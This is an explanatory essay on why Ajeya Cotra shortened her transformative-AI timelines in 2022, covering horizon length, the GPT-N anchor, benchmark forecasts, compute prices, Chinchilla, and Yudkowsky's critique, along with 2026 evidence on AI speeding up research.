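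The most direct evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and had confidential access to Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

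In July, with fewer data points, Wiblin had interpreted the same index differently. Anthropic's Mythos model had brought six months' worth of progress in three months, and then the old pace seemed to return, so he suspected a one-off gain from training a much larger model. METR's later assessment is evidence against that explanation, but outsiders can't check how strong it is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

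Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widened this range to two to three times because it was uncertain how much of the speed-up came from AI. She then squared it, following the Cobb–Douglas rule, to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raised her estimate for late 2026 to about tenfold.

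She noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

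By the same arithmetic, for progress to run ten times as fast, as in her 2022 example, researchers would have to work roughly 200 to 360 times as fast if computation grew no faster, and faster still if ideas get harder to find. A doubling is well short of the "manyfold" acceleration she had set as the threshold. It does support the first step in her argument, since AI that cannot yet replace researchers appears to have sped up AI progress at one leading company.

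OpenAI has published more about what its agents do and less about the resulting pace of research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* put agents' work at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computation. When new security rules restricted work on one class of models in August, other projects took up about 85% of the freed computation within a week, which suggests that researchers had plenty of ideas they lacked the computation to test.

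In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If AI had automated 46% of all AI research, Davidson's lower limit would imply a speed-up of about 1.85 times. The true share must be smaller, because researchers had chosen which tasks to hand over, and little of what agents produced was planning. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks and thought that computation might matter more over time.

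The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a similar claim from a third company, Google DeepMind. In an interview published on 29 November, its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, and links it to faster releases. A company can release models more often without doing research any faster, so the remark is much weaker evidence than METR's assessment of Anthropic.

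## Why did she come to think shorter, cheaper training might suffice?

Cotra's 2020 case for long horizons assumed that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. By 2022 she thought the first such models probably wouldn't need this ability, because a model that only has to speed up AI research can practise that work during training.

The main task she thought might need long horizons was learning itself. In the meta-learning project she pictured, each training episode requires the model to learn an unfamiliar, complex skill from scratch, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics, and then use it. A whole episode therefore yields only one data point. Unless researchers found clever shortcuts, she expected the effective horizon to be about as long as a person takes to learn the average skill in the set. This raised her median estimate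 of the horizon to several subjective hours.

In her interview with Filan, she separated this problem from ordinary noise. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its guesses needs more images, but it can process them in parallel. A model learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and the way to shorten that delay is to reward steps along the way. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but she expected their horizons to grow. Game-playing systems had horizons of about seven seconds in 2015 and five to ten minutes by 2020.

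### What a longer horizon costs

Training computation is proportional to the horizon. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* simplifies Cotra's neural-network anchors to H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the horizon in subjective seconds. The table below uses this formula and the medium-horizon anchor's assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms in every row.

| Effective horizon | Training FLOP, 2020 methods | Year affordable |
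|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10³⁰ | 2031 |
| 32 seconds | 3 × 10³¹ | 2035 |
| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 |

Shortening the horizon from 8.8 hours to one second cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of about 32,000 and brings the date forward by 13 years, more than Cotra's entire revision. But she moved only some of her probability towards shorter horizons.

### Why AI research might suit short horizons

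Her case rested on the data available for training models to program. There is a great deal of it, including public code, companies' internal code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises that developers could write for the purpose or generate with slightly smaller coding models. A model that learns slowly can compensate by practising on far more examples than any engineer ever sees. Code also shows most of the reasoning that went into it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and many of the experiments behind it.

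Feedback is also quick, because a computer can run a program, or train and score a small network, without waiting for events in the outside world. Cotra therefore thought a brute-force search through small design changes could do more for AI development than for most sciences.

She still expected AI systems to eventually learn new skills efficiently, but she now thought this would happen after inefficiently trained coding models, "operating pretty close to their training distributions", had already accelerated AI research enormously.

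The argument is weakest in assuming that AI research stays close to what a model has practised, since research is supposed to produce things nobody has done before. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from November 2023, the forecaster Ege Erdil argued that models' difficulty in applying skills learned on one task to another, known as poor transfer, was one of the main reasons AI would not speed up the economy or AI development very much. Cotra replied that a model could still speed up AI research if developers trained it directly to be very good at machine-learning engineering. They disagreed about how much of AI research is engineering, and neither could settle that by looking at the models of 2023.

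A small example from 2026 is relevant to the search part of her argument. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, set up a loop called "autoresearch", in which an AI agent proposes and tests improvements to a model. According to Fortune (2026), critics said he had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for automatically tuning a model's data and design. But AutoML tends to rely on random or evolutionary variation, whereas an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis about what to try. Karpathy said that neural architecture search, one of the older methods, was much weaker than his loop. Cotra had told Filan in 2021 that such searches didn't seem to have worked very well, so an agent that chooses its experiments would be an advance on what she had seen. The example doesn't yet show that such searches can find a new learning algorithm, which a reader of her post had doubted.

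Outside software, feedback is often slow however capable the model is. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the external world limits how fast AI can develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss how a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail under real conditions to learn from its failures, and how people may not want to be the test subjects. This is a good objection to the idea that short-horizon training could automate the whole economy, but it has less force against Cotra's 2022 argument, which needs quick feedback only in AI research.

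### The GPT-N anchor

The GPT-N anchor, named after OpenAI's series of language models, is the version of short-horizon training that needs the least compute. It scales a language model's computation up to roughly that of a brain. Cotra had thought of the idea in 2020 but had given it less attention.

Her old short-horizon anchor had spread its probability evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one and about 1,000 subjective seconds. She gave its mean as about 32 seconds, which is the midpoint on that scale; the ordinary average would be about 145. A language model gets a useful signal roughly every subjective second, so even the least demanding of her three neural-network anchors had assumed a training run needing about 32 times as much compute as scaling up a language model.

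How much time a 32-fold saving buys depends on how fast effective compute grows:

**years saved = log 32 / log (growth factor per year)**

In the table above, effective compute grows about 2.6-fold a year in the early 2030s, so the 32-fold saving is worth a little over three and a half years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected as 3.6-fold a year, which would make the saving worth 2.7 years. It gives the actual rate as 10.7-fold, which John Crox calculated from Epoch AI's data and projections. At that rate the saving is worth only a year and a half. Cheaper training matters most when growth is slow. After budgets and algorithms reach their ceilings in Cotra's 2020 model, affordable computation grows by 36% a year, and the same saving is worth 11 years.

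The anchor's effect on her median also depends on its weight. If she had given it 25%, all taken from the medium and long horizons, then it and the lifetime and short-horizon anchors would together have held half of the total weight. The halfway point in the hand calculation would have moved from 2044, the medium-horizon anchor's date, to somewhere between 2036 and 2043. She may have chosen a quite different weight.

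The hypothesis allowed developers to follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward for success, provided that this second stage needed many orders of magnitude less data. Cotra thought the hypothesis was most likely to come true this way, and she didn't claim that text prediction alone would produce TAI. The condition is strict because, if each attempt in the second stage takes 8.8 subjective hours, it uses as much computation as about 32,000 one-second data points. Reinforcement learning would then use less computation than the first stage only if the model made fewer than one attempt for every 32,000 first-stage data points.

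A reader of her post asked where the data for the first stage would come from. The reader took the report's median requirement to be 22 trillion data points and cited an estimate that public text came to about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The central values in Cotra's formula require far more data, about 6 × 10¹⁴ points, which is nearly 200 times the public supply even if every token counts as one. Audio, video and human feedback could fill part of the gap. Another reader expected researchers to find ways to use data more efficiently now that it had become a bottleneck. Either way, there was not enough text on the internet to train a literal GPT-N, and the anchor is best understood as a guess about how much computation training would take.

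### The evidence she rejected

Cotra was no more impressed than before by how AI systems learn. She wrote that the two years since her draft had brought little evidence that long-episode meta-learning needed less compute than she had thought, or that machine learning systems could learn as efficiently as humans without it. She had predicted that low-compute meta-learning would not appear, and she counted that prediction as correct.

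Other people pointed to few-shot prompting. If a prompt contains a couple of English sentences with their French translations, a language model will continue the pattern and translate the next one. Cotra thought this was weak evidence about the kind of learning she had in mind. The model has already learned both languages and only has to infer what the user wants, which a bilingual person would see at once. The learning problem therefore lasts only as long as it takes to read the prompt. She had not yet seen anyone use many rounds of back-and-forth to teach a language model a skill it definitely lacked.

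People also cited EfficientZero, a game-playing system that seemed to match human learning speed because it needed only a couple of hours' experience of each game. Cotra replied that they were comparing it with the wrong human achievement. EfficientZero used those hours to learn how the game behaves, for example that the paddle moves left and right or that touching an enemy is fatal. It then chose its moves by searching ahead through its own model of the game. A person watching the screen would work out the same facts in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds, so by that measure EfficientZero was 120 to 480 times slower than a person.

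The comparison is a little unfair, because people bring years of experience with moving objects, and often with other games, to that first minute, so part of the gap reflects what they already knew. Cotra also described two results that would have changed her mind. One was a model that trained on many different video games and then learned to play a new one decently with a few hours' experience. That test avoids the problem because the model would also bring earlier experience to the new game. The other was good performance on language tasks from a model trained on only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime. The participants in the 2023 dialogue agreed that a result like the first, in which a model trained on one genre of game quickly learned another, would shorten all of their timelines substantially.

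### Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon

Cotra's effective horizon length is how long a model has to work during training before it gets one useful signal. Since 2025, discussions of AI progress have mostly used "horizon" to mean METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a finished model completes about half the time. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the example in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), is 4 hours and 50 minutes.

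A model's METR horizon and its effective horizon can differ greatly. A language model has an effective horizon of about a second, whatever it can do after training. A StarCraft program that learns only from wins and losses has an effective horizon of about ten minutes, even if it loses every game. A longer METR horizon means a model is more capable, while a longer effective horizon means it takes more compute to train, so they have opposite implications for a forecast.

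METR's measure is easy to confuse with Cotra's. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, an essay critical of METR's measure, calls it "horizon length", nearly Cotra's own term. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, introduces METR's results with a long quotation of Cotra's 2020 definition and says only in a footnote that hers is somewhat different. The article does suggest a real connection between the two. Developers train mainly on short tasks because these are cheap and easy to grade, whereas a billion practice runs of a ten-hour video game would take ten billion hours. This may be why models do badly on long tasks.

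That is a hypothesis about what causes a short METR horizon, and it doesn't make the two numbers interchangeable. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats them as interchangeable when it argues that Cotra's "seconds" anchor is "ruled out" because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But her short-horizon anchor implied that about 10³¹ FLOP of training, with feedback every few seconds or minutes, would be enough for transformative AI, not that a model able to do seconds-long tasks would be transformative. Only a training run of that size could rule it out.

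Forecasters can use METR's measure to estimate the computation TAI needs, but only by a different method from Cotra's. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's horizons to set the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This replaces a guess about feedback with an extrapolation from performance, which avoids Cotra's hardest input but depends on how well METR's tasks represent real work.

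### Reinforcement learning on longer tasks

Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning much more heavily, often rewarding a model only for the final outcome of a long task, the kind of sparse feedback that worried Cotra in 2020. In the research that *Beyond The Last Horizon* discusses, METR suggested that such training might explain why the time horizon it measures had begun to grow faster. Such training might also use computation more efficiently than text prediction as tasks get longer. METR allowed that the gains could be a one-off from easy improvements. That now looks less likely, since *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, though Cotra doesn't take the exact number literally.

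Programming has gone much as she expected. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a test of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in 14 hours for $251, and the test's developers estimated that it would take a person two to 17 weeks. No model completed the hardest tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% success rate on some software tasks that take people years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and at 90% reliability the task length falls to hours or days. In a comment on the piece, the author added that his system mostly split each task into pieces, and that current models effectively needed this to perform well.

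All of this is consistent with the view that short-horizon skills, combined in the right way, can accomplish much in software. It fits less well with her further step from software to research, because the Redwood forecast leaves out new ideas. Quick feedback can also mislead. In March 2026, METR found that the maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in a popular benchmark. Cotra's definition of effective horizon length already covers this case, because a model needs more data to tell whether it has improved when the signal is biased. The effective horizon for code that maintainers would accept may be much longer than the time it takes to run the tests.

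The growth of reinforcement learning also gives some reason to doubt the GPT-N anchor, which assumes that this stage stays small. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* noted that GPT-5 probably was not built on a much better text-prediction model than its predecessors were, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning comes to make up most of the training cost, the total could rise well above the anchor's estimate.

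A more direct test of the anchor may come soon. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training runs will reach the anchor's 10³⁰ in the first half of 2027. A disappointing model at that scale would count against the hypothesis but not refute it, because the brain estimate behind the anchor could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

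Long coding runs reveal less about whether models can now learn on the job, because a model can get the same score by learning something new during weeks' worth of programming or by drawing on what it practised in training. *Beyond The Last Horizon* reports that METR chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to learn their way around and become useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might then be able to pick up the context of a job as they do. But METR (2026) cautioned in January that its tasks are all self-contained and that none involves repeated exchanges with a person. Its time horizon therefore can't show whether anyone has taught a model a new skill over many rounds of conversation, which Cotra was still waiting for in 2022.

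## How much of the change came from what AI systems had actually done?

Cotra's fifth and sixth reasons, continued gains from scale and surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks, were about the performance of AI systems between 2020 and 2022. She thought the gains from scale justified only a modest change, and she couldn't tell how big a change the benchmark results justified.

### Deep learning had not hit a wall

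In her 2020 model, Cotra had already given an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would produce transformative AI with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Over the next two years, bigger training runs kept producing better models, and deep learning did not "hit a wall". She had expected this, so she learned little from it.

A rough calculation using Bayes' rule suggests that two years without scaling failing explain little of the change. An 80% probability that scaling works is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that, if scaling was eventually going to fail, there was a 20% chance that the failure would show by 2022. Two years without a failure are then 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely if scaling works as if it doesn't, so the odds rise to 5 to 1, or 83%, and her median moves by less than a year. If the chance of an early failure was 50%, the probability rises to 89% and the median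 moves by about two years.

Even if Cotra had become certain that scaling would work, her median would have moved only from 2050 to about 2046. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 would have risen from 15% to about 19%, but she raised it to 35%.

### The benchmark contest

The evidence of surprisingly fast progress came from a contest run by the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In August 2021 the group asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 60 to 70 forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions.

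| Benchmark | What it tests | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images that someone has altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

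The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The best MATH score when they made their predictions was 6.9%, and the paper that introduced the benchmark had said that scale alone would not bring substantial progress on it. Steinhardt had thought the forecasters were too optimistic about MATH. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted the results less accurately than the forecasters did, though nobody had recorded such researchers' predictions in advance.

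The forecasters' error on MATH was so large partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Either way, Minerva's score came about three years earlier than they had expected, since they had forecast 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

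The forecasters may not have been very good. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the team's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had published his own predictions, thought the software might explain his miss on MMLU but very probably not his miss on MATH.

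Some forecasts for the following year were more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares that year's results with several sets of forecasts, including Steinhardt's own. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did, but the Hypermind forecasters were again far off on MMLU. The surprise of 2022 therefore seems to have depended partly on who was forecasting.

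This is relevant to Cotra because she hadn't closely tracked particular abilities herself, and wrote that for near-term achievements she would probably have deferred to "superforecasters and the like". Superforecasters predicted such achievements poorly. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed, reports that they had given the eventual results on MATH and MMLU probabilities of only 9.3% and 7.2%, while experts in the field had given 21.4% and 25%.

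### From test scores to years

Cotra couldn't convert the surprise into years because her forecast didn't include test scores or any other measure of what a model of GPT-3's size could do. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1/1,700 as many as the transformative model she had in mind.

A comparison with animals doesn't help either, because evolution shaped a mouse's brain to survive as a mouse. Cotra joked that to predict near-term progress she'd have needed to know how well a mouse could code if it had been "bred over millennia to write code instead of be a mouse". A score of 50% on MATH therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted her model. She took the result as some reason for an earlier date, but was "pretty unsure how much" and acknowledged that it might deserve more weight than she was giving it.

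None of the four benchmarks tested programming. In mid-2022, the best-known code model was OpenAI's Codex, which powered GitHub's Copilot assistant. In OpenAI's 2021 tests, it had solved about 29% of a set of short Python exercises at the first attempt. DeepMind's AlphaCode had ranked around the middle of human competitors in programming contests. Cotra didn't list these advances as a reason for her revision, and the coding products of the day disappointed her. The common account is more accurate about reasoning, since the results on MATH were the largest surprise in the contest she cited.

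### A one-time correction to the price of computation

Her last reason was also partly about events, in this case in the chip market. She had assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Her reference chip, the Nvidia V100, can do at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rented for about $1 an hour. If a training run uses a third of that capacity, a dollar buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to her figure. In 2022 she decided that her assumptions about the chip, the rental price and the share of capacity used had all been too pessimistic.

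| 2020 assumption | Correction | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| The V100 is the reference chip | The A100, which replaced it in 2020, did two to three times as much per dollar | 2.5 |
| Rental at about $1 an hour | Big companies get prices two to three times better | 2.5 |
| Training uses about a third of a chip's capacity | Developers had raised this to about half | 1.5 |

Multiplied together, the factors come to 9.4, which she called nearly ten.

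She could have made some of this correction in 2020. According to draft passages that Hadshar quotes, a technical adviser had already told her that the A100 was substantially more powerful than the V100. She used this as evidence about how fast prices would fall but did not change the starting point. She also called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of her estimates, because she had not read the industry's technical reports or interviewed a hardware expert about them.

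The discount for big companies is the hardest factor to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also says that technology companies pay much less internally than their customers do. It adds that Google may pay less per hour for its own chips, but first had to pay to develop several generations of them.

Cotra still assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. *Trends in GPU price-performance* supports that assumption. It found a doubling time of about 2.5 years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers typically used. At Cotra's rate, FLOP per dollar takes eight years to grow by a factor of 9.4.

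The correction moves the date of TAI by less than that, because budgets were growing and algorithms were improving too. If all three trends are still running when the curves cross, it brings the date forward by about two and a half years. It brings the medium-horizon anchor's date forward by about four years, as in the earlier hand calculation, because the curves then cross before algorithmic gains run out. If the curves cross after algorithmic gains have run out and budgets have reached their ceiling, the correction brings the date forward by about seven years.

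### Chinchilla

The strongest evidence for a later date came from a DeepMind study of March 2022. Earlier research had suggested that developers with more computation should spend most of it on larger models and only a little on more data. DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. It then trained Chinchilla with as much computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its MMLU score of 67.5% was the result that had surprised the Hypermind forecasters, so Cotra's list included Chinchilla as evidence for both an earlier and a later date.

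*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* raises the exponent α in Cotra's training formula from 0.8 to 1. The researcher Jacob Hilton worked out the effect in the comments on a post linking to the paper (nostalgebraist, 2022). If a transformative model has 100,000 times as many parameters as current ones, the new exponent multiplies its training computation by 100,000^0.2, or 10. Hilton thought this would delay TAI by a few years in forecasts that relied on the neural-network anchors.

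Chinchilla's proportions lead to the same figure. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. At that ratio, Cotra's model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, ten times her central estimate. In the hand calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, this would delay the crossing from 2044 to about 2051. The correction to FLOP per dollar would almost exactly cancel that delay, returning the date to about 2044.

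Yet Cotra thought her reasons for later dates were much weaker than her reasons for earlier ones. One justification is that 0.8 had only been her central estimate for the exponent. As nostalgebraist noted, the draft gave substantial probability to values of 1 or more, so the forecast already included part of the extra compute.

Several readers thought she had the direction of the effect wrong. One argued under her post that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only bring TAI closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with shorter timelines than hers, had similarly told Hilton in March that any given level of performance now cost less than people had believed.

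The disagreement comes from what each side holds fixed. Cotra's method fixes the size of the model, using the brain as a guide, and then estimates how much data a model of that size should have, so a higher estimate makes the training run cost more. Someone who instead fixes the level of performance finds that a smaller model with more data can reach it for less. nostalgebraist concluded that Chinchilla ought to shorten actual timelines but lengthen the one in Cotra's report, because that timeline depends on the arrival of a "sufficiently expensive model", however good cheaper models become.

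Cotra's reading makes sense if the brain has roughly the best balance of size and experience, which there is some reason to doubt. Doubling an animal's training data means roughly doubling the length of its childhood, which gives it far more time to die before it reproduces, while doubling the size of its brain mainly takes more food. Evolution may therefore have favoured brains that are larger and less trained than would be optimal under DeepMind's rule, in which case a network smaller than the brain could match it. But the brain may instead have a better way of learning, and then a rule about language models doesn't apply to it.

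Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, gave reasons to expect both faster and slower progress. Developers could improve their models at once, without new ideas or bigger budgets, by following Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and training data. Nardo estimated that Google had recently spent about $12 million training a model with 540 billion parameters and wasted $9 million of it by making the model too large for its data. But following the rule would also make developers run out of text sooner, in December 2023 instead of May 2025 if only 3.2 trillion tokens were available.

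Nardo also argued that the need for so much data was encouraging, because people learn language from far less text and so there must be a lot of room for better methods. A reader objected that people can know about an inefficiency without knowing when someone will fix it.

On balance, the readers who disagreed with Cotra seem right about which way Chinchilla should move the date. Getting the same performance with less compute doesn't make TAI harder to build, though it can show that a forecaster underestimated how much compute one particular model needs. But the effect may be small. Hilton doubted that Chinchilla amounted to several years of progress beyond what people should already have expected. If that's right, Chinchilla gives little reason to move the date.

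### Few useful products

Cotra was also "somewhat surprised" that companies hadn't done more to turn language models into products with value beyond novelty. She took this as some evidence that the models were less impressive than they had seemed to her, or that getting economic value from a capable model was harder than she had believed. When a reader asked what she had expected, she mentioned personal assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people liked more than they seemed to like Codex.

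One reader suggested that companies were holding back for another reason, the risk of a public-relations disaster if a model said something harmful. Executives at companies such as Google probably worried about that risk more than the readers of her post did. If so, the lack of products showed little about what the models could do. Another reader was already using an image generator to make album covers for a musician friend, which was a real use but not the kind of commercial success she had in mind.

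Weak sales were also relevant to her fourth reason, which depended on early AI products attracting more investment. When she predicted that feedback in August 2022, there was little revenue to support the prediction. Large revenues came later, and weak sales were the first of her reasons for a later date to stop applying.

### Reflection and events

Cotra attributed the changes largely to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", rather than to events in the world. A reader quoted this line in 2026 under *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her top four reasons all fit her description. She had already raised the fourth among the open questions in her draft, where she mentioned that research progress depends on investment.

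The effects of Cotra's own reflection can't be completely separated from those of events. She might have given less thought to coding models as a route to TAI if Codex hadn't existed, and people who had watched GPT-3 and its successors would have discussed timelines with her differently in 2022 than in 2019. But ChatGPT, which changed most people's view of AI, played no part, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, almost four months after she posted her new dates.

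## What did critics of the method say, and which criticisms did she accept?

Cotra credited conversations for much of the change. The people who persuaded her mostly accepted her method but disputed its inputs. The best-known attack on the draft, published by Eliezer Yudkowsky in December 2021, rejected the method altogether. Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, expected advanced AI sooner than she did. He wrote theEDITED piece as an invented dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and an imaginary Open Philanthropy.

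### Does biology say anything about the cost of AI?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he thought Cotra had repeated a mistake made by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Cotra's explanation was that such forecasts left out the computation needed for training, but Yudkowsky thought Moravec's mistake was deeper.

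In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power someone with that knowledge would need. A forecaster can extrapolate available computing power from a graph, but nobody has a graph of the relevant knowledge or knows how much it reduces the need for hardware. Biology supplies only one data point, the amount of computing power that evolution needed, and evolution works very differently from an engineer.

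Yudkowsky compared computation with electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they would use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only sounds more reasonable because people know less about how either one uses it.

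This criticism works better against Cotra's evolution anchor, which assumes that researchers might need about as much computation as evolution used, than against her three neural-network anchors, which had 65% of the weight. In those three, only the model's size comes from biology, and the amount of training data per parameter comes from trends in real networks. More computation had also been improving real networks in a fairly regular way, which is a reason to count FLOP that doesn't apply to watts.

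Yudkowsky was confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. He also estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. One commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought instead that the brain was already close to the limits for any practical computer.

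In 2023 a reader of a later review of the dispute argued that language models had settled it. At one byte per synapse, the brain would need about 86 terabytes of memory, while GPT-3, at 0.35 terabytes, seemed to hold more facts than a person can learn. But GPT-3 was far from transformative, so the comparison shows only that storing facts takes less hardware than a brain has.

In Open Philanthropy's reply, Karnofsky called the method the biggest influence on his view of timelines, apart from his trust in other people's judgment. He wrote that most of Yudkowsky's criticism seemed to target assumptions about how people would develop TAI that the draft explicitly didn't make. Two weeks before Yudkowsky's essay, Karnofsky had already defended the method as a way to estimate roughly the latest date for TAI. He argued that if 2020 AI methods would work with enough computation, better ones could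 only make TAI arrive sooner.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He has an imaginary Open Philanthropy call the forecast a "soft upper bound", and replies that people who don't know how to build AI may also need far more computing power than a biological estimate suggests, as happened with Moravec's estimate. Cotra had allowed for this by giving a 10% probability to all the biological estimates being too low. Karnofsky's reply seems right as a defence of the method, but it defends the 2050 median less well, because a median is the date by which someone should expect a 50% chance, not a rough latest date.

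### Would a new method arrive first?

Yudkowsky expected AI earlier because he thought researchers would not spend 30 years just scaling up deep learning. If deep learning was going to succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, somebody would probably find a better approach first. His imaginary opponent objects that a new approach might take decades to find or need even more computation, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec had assumed.

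Although he had just dismissed all biological comparisons, he replied with one of his own. He argued that training falls somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an efficient learner gets a lot out of little experience. He expected new methods to move AI towards the childhood end. In Cotra's estimates, before her adjustments, a childhood takes 10²⁴ FLOP and evolution 10⁴¹, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

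Shulman, who wrote the most popular comment on the essay, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Much progress in software also depended on hardware, because more computation lets researchers run more experiments and use methods that were previously impractical. On his view, new methods tend to appear once there is enough computation to try them.

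Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked whether Eliza-style chatbots, which follow simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 if given enough hardware. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm has a range over which more computation improves its results, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range.

Christiano's data from computer chess suggested that, with modern software, a competitor could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. With modern hardware and the old software, the same win would have cost less than a thousandth as much. But software looks far more important for reaching the standard of 2015, because extra hardware barely improves old programs at that level. Forecasting TAI is more like the second case, since nobody had reached the target, so the chess results give some support to Kosoy's worry.

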